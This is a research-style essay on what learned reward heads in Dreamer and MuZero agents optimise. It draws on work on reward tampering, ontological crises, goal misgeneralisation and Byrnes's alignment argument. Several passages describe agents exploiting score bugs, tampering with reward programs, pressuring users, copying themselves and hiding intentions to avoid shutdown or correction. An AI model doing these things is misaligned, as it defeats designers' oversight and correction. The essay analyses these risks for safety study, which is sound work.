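What the trained agent pursues also depends on whether it is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after a training cut-off an agent only optimises its actions, whereas a continual learner optimises them while it keeps learning. A ship whose training has stopped would go on shooting barrels. A ship that keeps learning stores the zero reward and trains on it. If its latent state records only that something exploded, and three in ten explosions are barrels, the head's best prediction for any explosion is 7. If the encoder learns to distinguish barrels from other explosions, the head can predict 0 for barrels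 and 10 for the rest.

### Goals defined over a learned model

In 2011, several researchers asked how to give an agent a goal about the world rather than about its reward signal. Daniel Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes such an agent as having a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores outcomes, and learning how much weight to give each one.

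In the shooting game, the pool might contain "explosions" and "destroyed targets", with a probability of 0.5 each. An exploding barrel has an expected utility of $0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5$ and an exploding target 10, so the agent shoots the target even though its recordings don't determine which function is right. A single reward head outputs one number for the barrel, which doesn't represent the ambiguity. An ensemble of heads can represent it, but only if their outputs for barrels happen to differ. The drawback of Dewey's approach is that the designer must specify what counts as evidence for each utility function.

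In Hibbard's own proposal, the agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from that model. Hibbard aimed to prevent self-delusion, in which an agent falsifies its observations to get a high score.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an observable variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable, and it can overwrite what it observes. If it leaves its observations alone, it predicts three steps in four correctly and guesses the fourth, for an average reward of $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$. If it fakes them, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so deluding itself lowers its reward. The argument depends on the environment's randomness, since an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic world wouldn't need to keep observing it.

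The designer can't point to a variable in the agent's model before the agent has learned that model. Hibbard's utility functions therefore contain a specification, such as a description of a person, which the agent matches to some structure in its model. The match can fail, or change as learning continues. In a Dreamer or MuZero agent, the reward head makes the match, which it learns from received rewards.

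That removes much of the protection. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a utility function over states can itself lead to self-delusion if it gives the highest score to states in which the agent has fixed its reward at the maximum. Hibbard replied that model-based utility functions are different in spirit, but the objection applies directly to a reward head because it is trained on the reward the agent receives, whatever produced it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that errors in the environment model cause errors in any utility function computed from it.

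### When the world model changes

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to a goal when the agent replaces the model in which the goal was defined. In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc translates the goal with a map $\phi$, which assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to. The method searches for $\phi$ and a second map from old states to new ones, so that each model predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible.

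In the best of ten searches, the ends of the new five-cell corridor mapped to the ends of the old four-cell one, and the middle cell mapped about half to each of the two old inner cells. The goal was therefore preserved, with a utility of 1 for the right end and 0 elsewhere. But if the original goal had been the third cell, the same map would give the new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it isn't practical for large models.

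In joint training, the model changes with every update, and no explicit step translates the goal from the old model to the new one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the first state is "target hit" and a fixed head multiplies the first number by 10, its output falls from 9 to 1 when the second model replaces the first, although nothing in the game has changed.

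Everitt and colleagues note that a matching update to the reward function would preserve the objective. Joint training makes this update for situations in the replay buffer, because the head's error rises there and the reward gradient corrects it. In other situations, the error may go uncorrected.

A linear head shows this. Let $t$ be 1 when the ship hits a target and $e$ be 1 when something explodes, and let the head predict

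$$\hat r=w_t\,t+w_e\,e.$$

In the recordings, $t$ and $e$ are always equal, so any weights with $w_t+w_e=10$ predict every reward perfectly. For an exploding barrel, $t=0$ and $e=1$, so the output is $w_e$, which could be anything. MuZero's loss penalises squared weights, which favours $w_t=w_e=5$ among the perfect fits, so the output for the barrel is 5.

Now suppose another training signal leads the encoder to store explosions as $3e$. A perfect fit then requires $w_t+3w_e=10$, and the smallest such weights are 1 and 3. The barrel's predicted reward nearly doubles, to $3\times3=9$, while the reward error on recorded data stays at zero. Only reward data on barrels can determine what the head outputs for them. For example, one recorded barrel explosion with a reward of 0 would force $w_e=0$ under either encoding.

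Freezing the encoder, dynamics model and head, as Dreamer 4 does while its policy trains in imagination, also stops this drift. But if the barrel is worth 9 when they are frozen, it stays at 9.

### Changing the reward or the head

An agent might also raise its reward by interfering with whatever computes it. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering, and they distinguish altering the reward function from feeding it false information, as when a self-driving car uses a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. They ask when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that it can tamper and that doing so would raise its reward.

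Their main example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Standing on either of two special tiles switches the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. Visiting a user sets the rewards to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. The best policy depends on how the agent scores its plans:

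| How the agent scores plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it expects to receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| By the present reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the present reward function, ignoring later changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

Dreamer and MuZero seem to belong in the last row. They score imagined states with the current reward head, and their rollouts don't model how later training will change that head. They therefore predict no gain from altering or protecting the head's weights. Everitt and colleagues prove that a similar agent, which scores its own beliefs, has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. But their proof assumes a fixed reward function, which joint training doesn't provide.

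Putting these agents in the last row has a more basic problem. The grid's reward function is a program in the environment, and the head predicts that program's output. After training on episodes with different tile settings, the head can learn that diamonds give a reward of +1 under one setting and −1 under another. A rollout that switches the tiles and then collects everything now gets the highest predicted return. The agent therefore has a reason to tamper with the program, though not with its head, and in that respect it belongs in the first row.

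The corner bug in the shooting game shows how such behaviour could start. At first the head predicts 0 reward for the corner, so the planner has no reason to go there. But if exploration takes the ship there in one episode out of 1,000, the chance of avoiding it for 10,000 episodes is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%. Once the ship arrives, the replay buffer records 100 points per step as true rewards, the head learns to predict them, and the planner starts to choose the corner. The agent doesn't need to represent the score counter or understand that it is broken. Acting in the real environment usually corrects reward predictions that are too high, but here it trains the agent to exploit the bug.

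One remedy from Everitt and colleagues is to score outcomes with the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. A rough equivalent for a reward head would be to train it only on rewards collected by a cautious policy that stays out of the corner, so that the bug's rewards never enter the training data. But the head would then have no data on many of the places the learned policy visits, which makes model exploitation more likely.

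### Is reward what the agent optimises?

Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimization target of trained agents, a claim that *Two notions of a goal* also discusses. On this view, reward changes an agent's network by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. If an agent earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise trash and move it to the bin. The agent could later learn that pressing a button delivers its reward and still have no tendency to press it.

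Selecting agents for high reward doesn't settle what they pursue, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as explosions in the shooting game's recordings. Turner also argues that an agent trained to collect trash would have a reason to avoid the button if it predicted that pressing the button would retrain it to do something else.

Turner's argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods without a world model. It partly fits DreamerV3, which uses Reinforce, a policy-gradient method, but it fits MuZero less well because MuZero explicitly searches for high predicted reward and value. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

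Much of this disagreement is about what "reward" refers to. MuZero's search optimises the head's output and the value estimates, so it pursues the reward signal only as far as these networks predict it. Turner's test for a reward optimiser is whether it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In the shooting game, that could be a choice between the corner and a target that no longer gives reward. An agent that has never visited the corner has no predicted reward leading it there. Once the head has learned the corner's rewards, the same agent goes to the corner. The test result therefore depends on the training data as well as the algorithm.

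Neither result would make the ship safe to rely on. A ship that shoots barrels instead of seeking the reward signal still isn't doing what the designer wanted.

### Byrnes's case that the problem is unsolved

*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that more capable agents of this general kind would be dangerous. The essay responds to a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose earlier work includes the Predictron and Dyna. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable signals. If a user asks for help with fitness, the agent's reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. A neural network would combine such signals and adapt to the user's feedback.

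One of the two ways Byrnes says this can fail is specification gaming, in which the reward function rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. For example, if the reward is based on a wearable tracker's step count, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker.

The second, goal misgeneralisation, is closer to the problem with the reward head. Agents of this type judge complex plans with a learned value function, which approximates the true reward in familiar situations but can differ from it in new ones, and an inventive plan is new by definition. The true reward can correct the value function only after the agent carries out the plan, which is too late for some plans, such as copying itself to another computer or editing its reward function. The same argument applies to a reward head that scores plans before the agent acts.

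Designers currently deal with both failures by training an agent, watching what it does and changing the setup if it misbehaves. Byrnes expects this to work for some time. It would stop working if an agent could plan around the designers' intervention, for instance by hiding its intentions until they could no longer shut it down.

Byrnes thinks adapting the reward to user feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent could raise its score by pressuring the user into giving good feedback. A system that chooses among many possible reward functions is no safer if all of them reward dangerous behaviour. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects these failures to become serious in future agents, partly because designers write reward functions in code, not natural language.

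In reply, a reader of the essay suggests that developers may have to solve much of specification gaming anyway to build very capable systems, and that the solutions could then help with alignment. Byrnes accepts that an agent that keeps learning soon gets data on any new situation it enters. That narrows the danger from misgeneralisation to special cases, mainly irreversible actions and states the agent deliberately avoids exploring. Byrnes also thinks a good reward function probably exists, although nobody has found one.

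Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on Turner being wrong, because Byrnes says it makes no difference whether an agent behaves badly because it is thinking about its reward signal or because the behaviour scores well by its learned values.

The first half of the case is well supported for today's Dreamer and MuZero agents, since their learned predictions diverge from real rewards on unfamiliar actions, and planning can exploit the difference. The second half concerns agents whose world models include their designers and the effects of being retrained. DreamerV3's 15-step rollouts in a control task and MuZero's search in an Atari game include neither. Whether such agents would resist correction depends partly on which row of Everitt and colleagues' table they fall into. An agent would have a reason to avoid the user if it plans around changes to its own reward function, but not if it ignores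 them.

### An experiment that would separate the goals

Byrnes notes examples of goal misgeneralisation in the AI literature but considers humans the clearest case. For example, someone may avoid an addictive drug because they expect to regret taking it, even though the drug would be highly rewarding.

The false alarms that Lee and colleagues found in Crafter nearly show a learned reward head learning the wrong one of two equally good explanations of its data. But Lee and colleagues had changed the training targets, so the data did not support both explanations equally.

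The shooting game would allow a cleaner test:

1. Train several agents on levels where only targets explode, and check that their heads predict reward accurately on fresh episodes of the same kind.
2. Switch learning off and offer each agent a choice between a barrel and an armoured target. Record the predicted reward for each as well as the choice.
3. Replace MuZero's head with the true reward function and repeat the choice. If the ship stops shooting barrels, the head was responsible. If it continues, the likely causes are the value network, the policy prior or a dynamics model that predicts the wrong outcome. For DreamerV3, retrain the actor in imagination with the corrected rewards first.
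4. Restore the original agents, switch learning back on, and count how many barrels each one shoots before it stops.

The last number is the most relevant to Byrnes's concern. Wasting twenty shells to learn what a barrel is worth may be reasonable, but even one wasted shell is too many if a barrel explosion destroys the ship for good.
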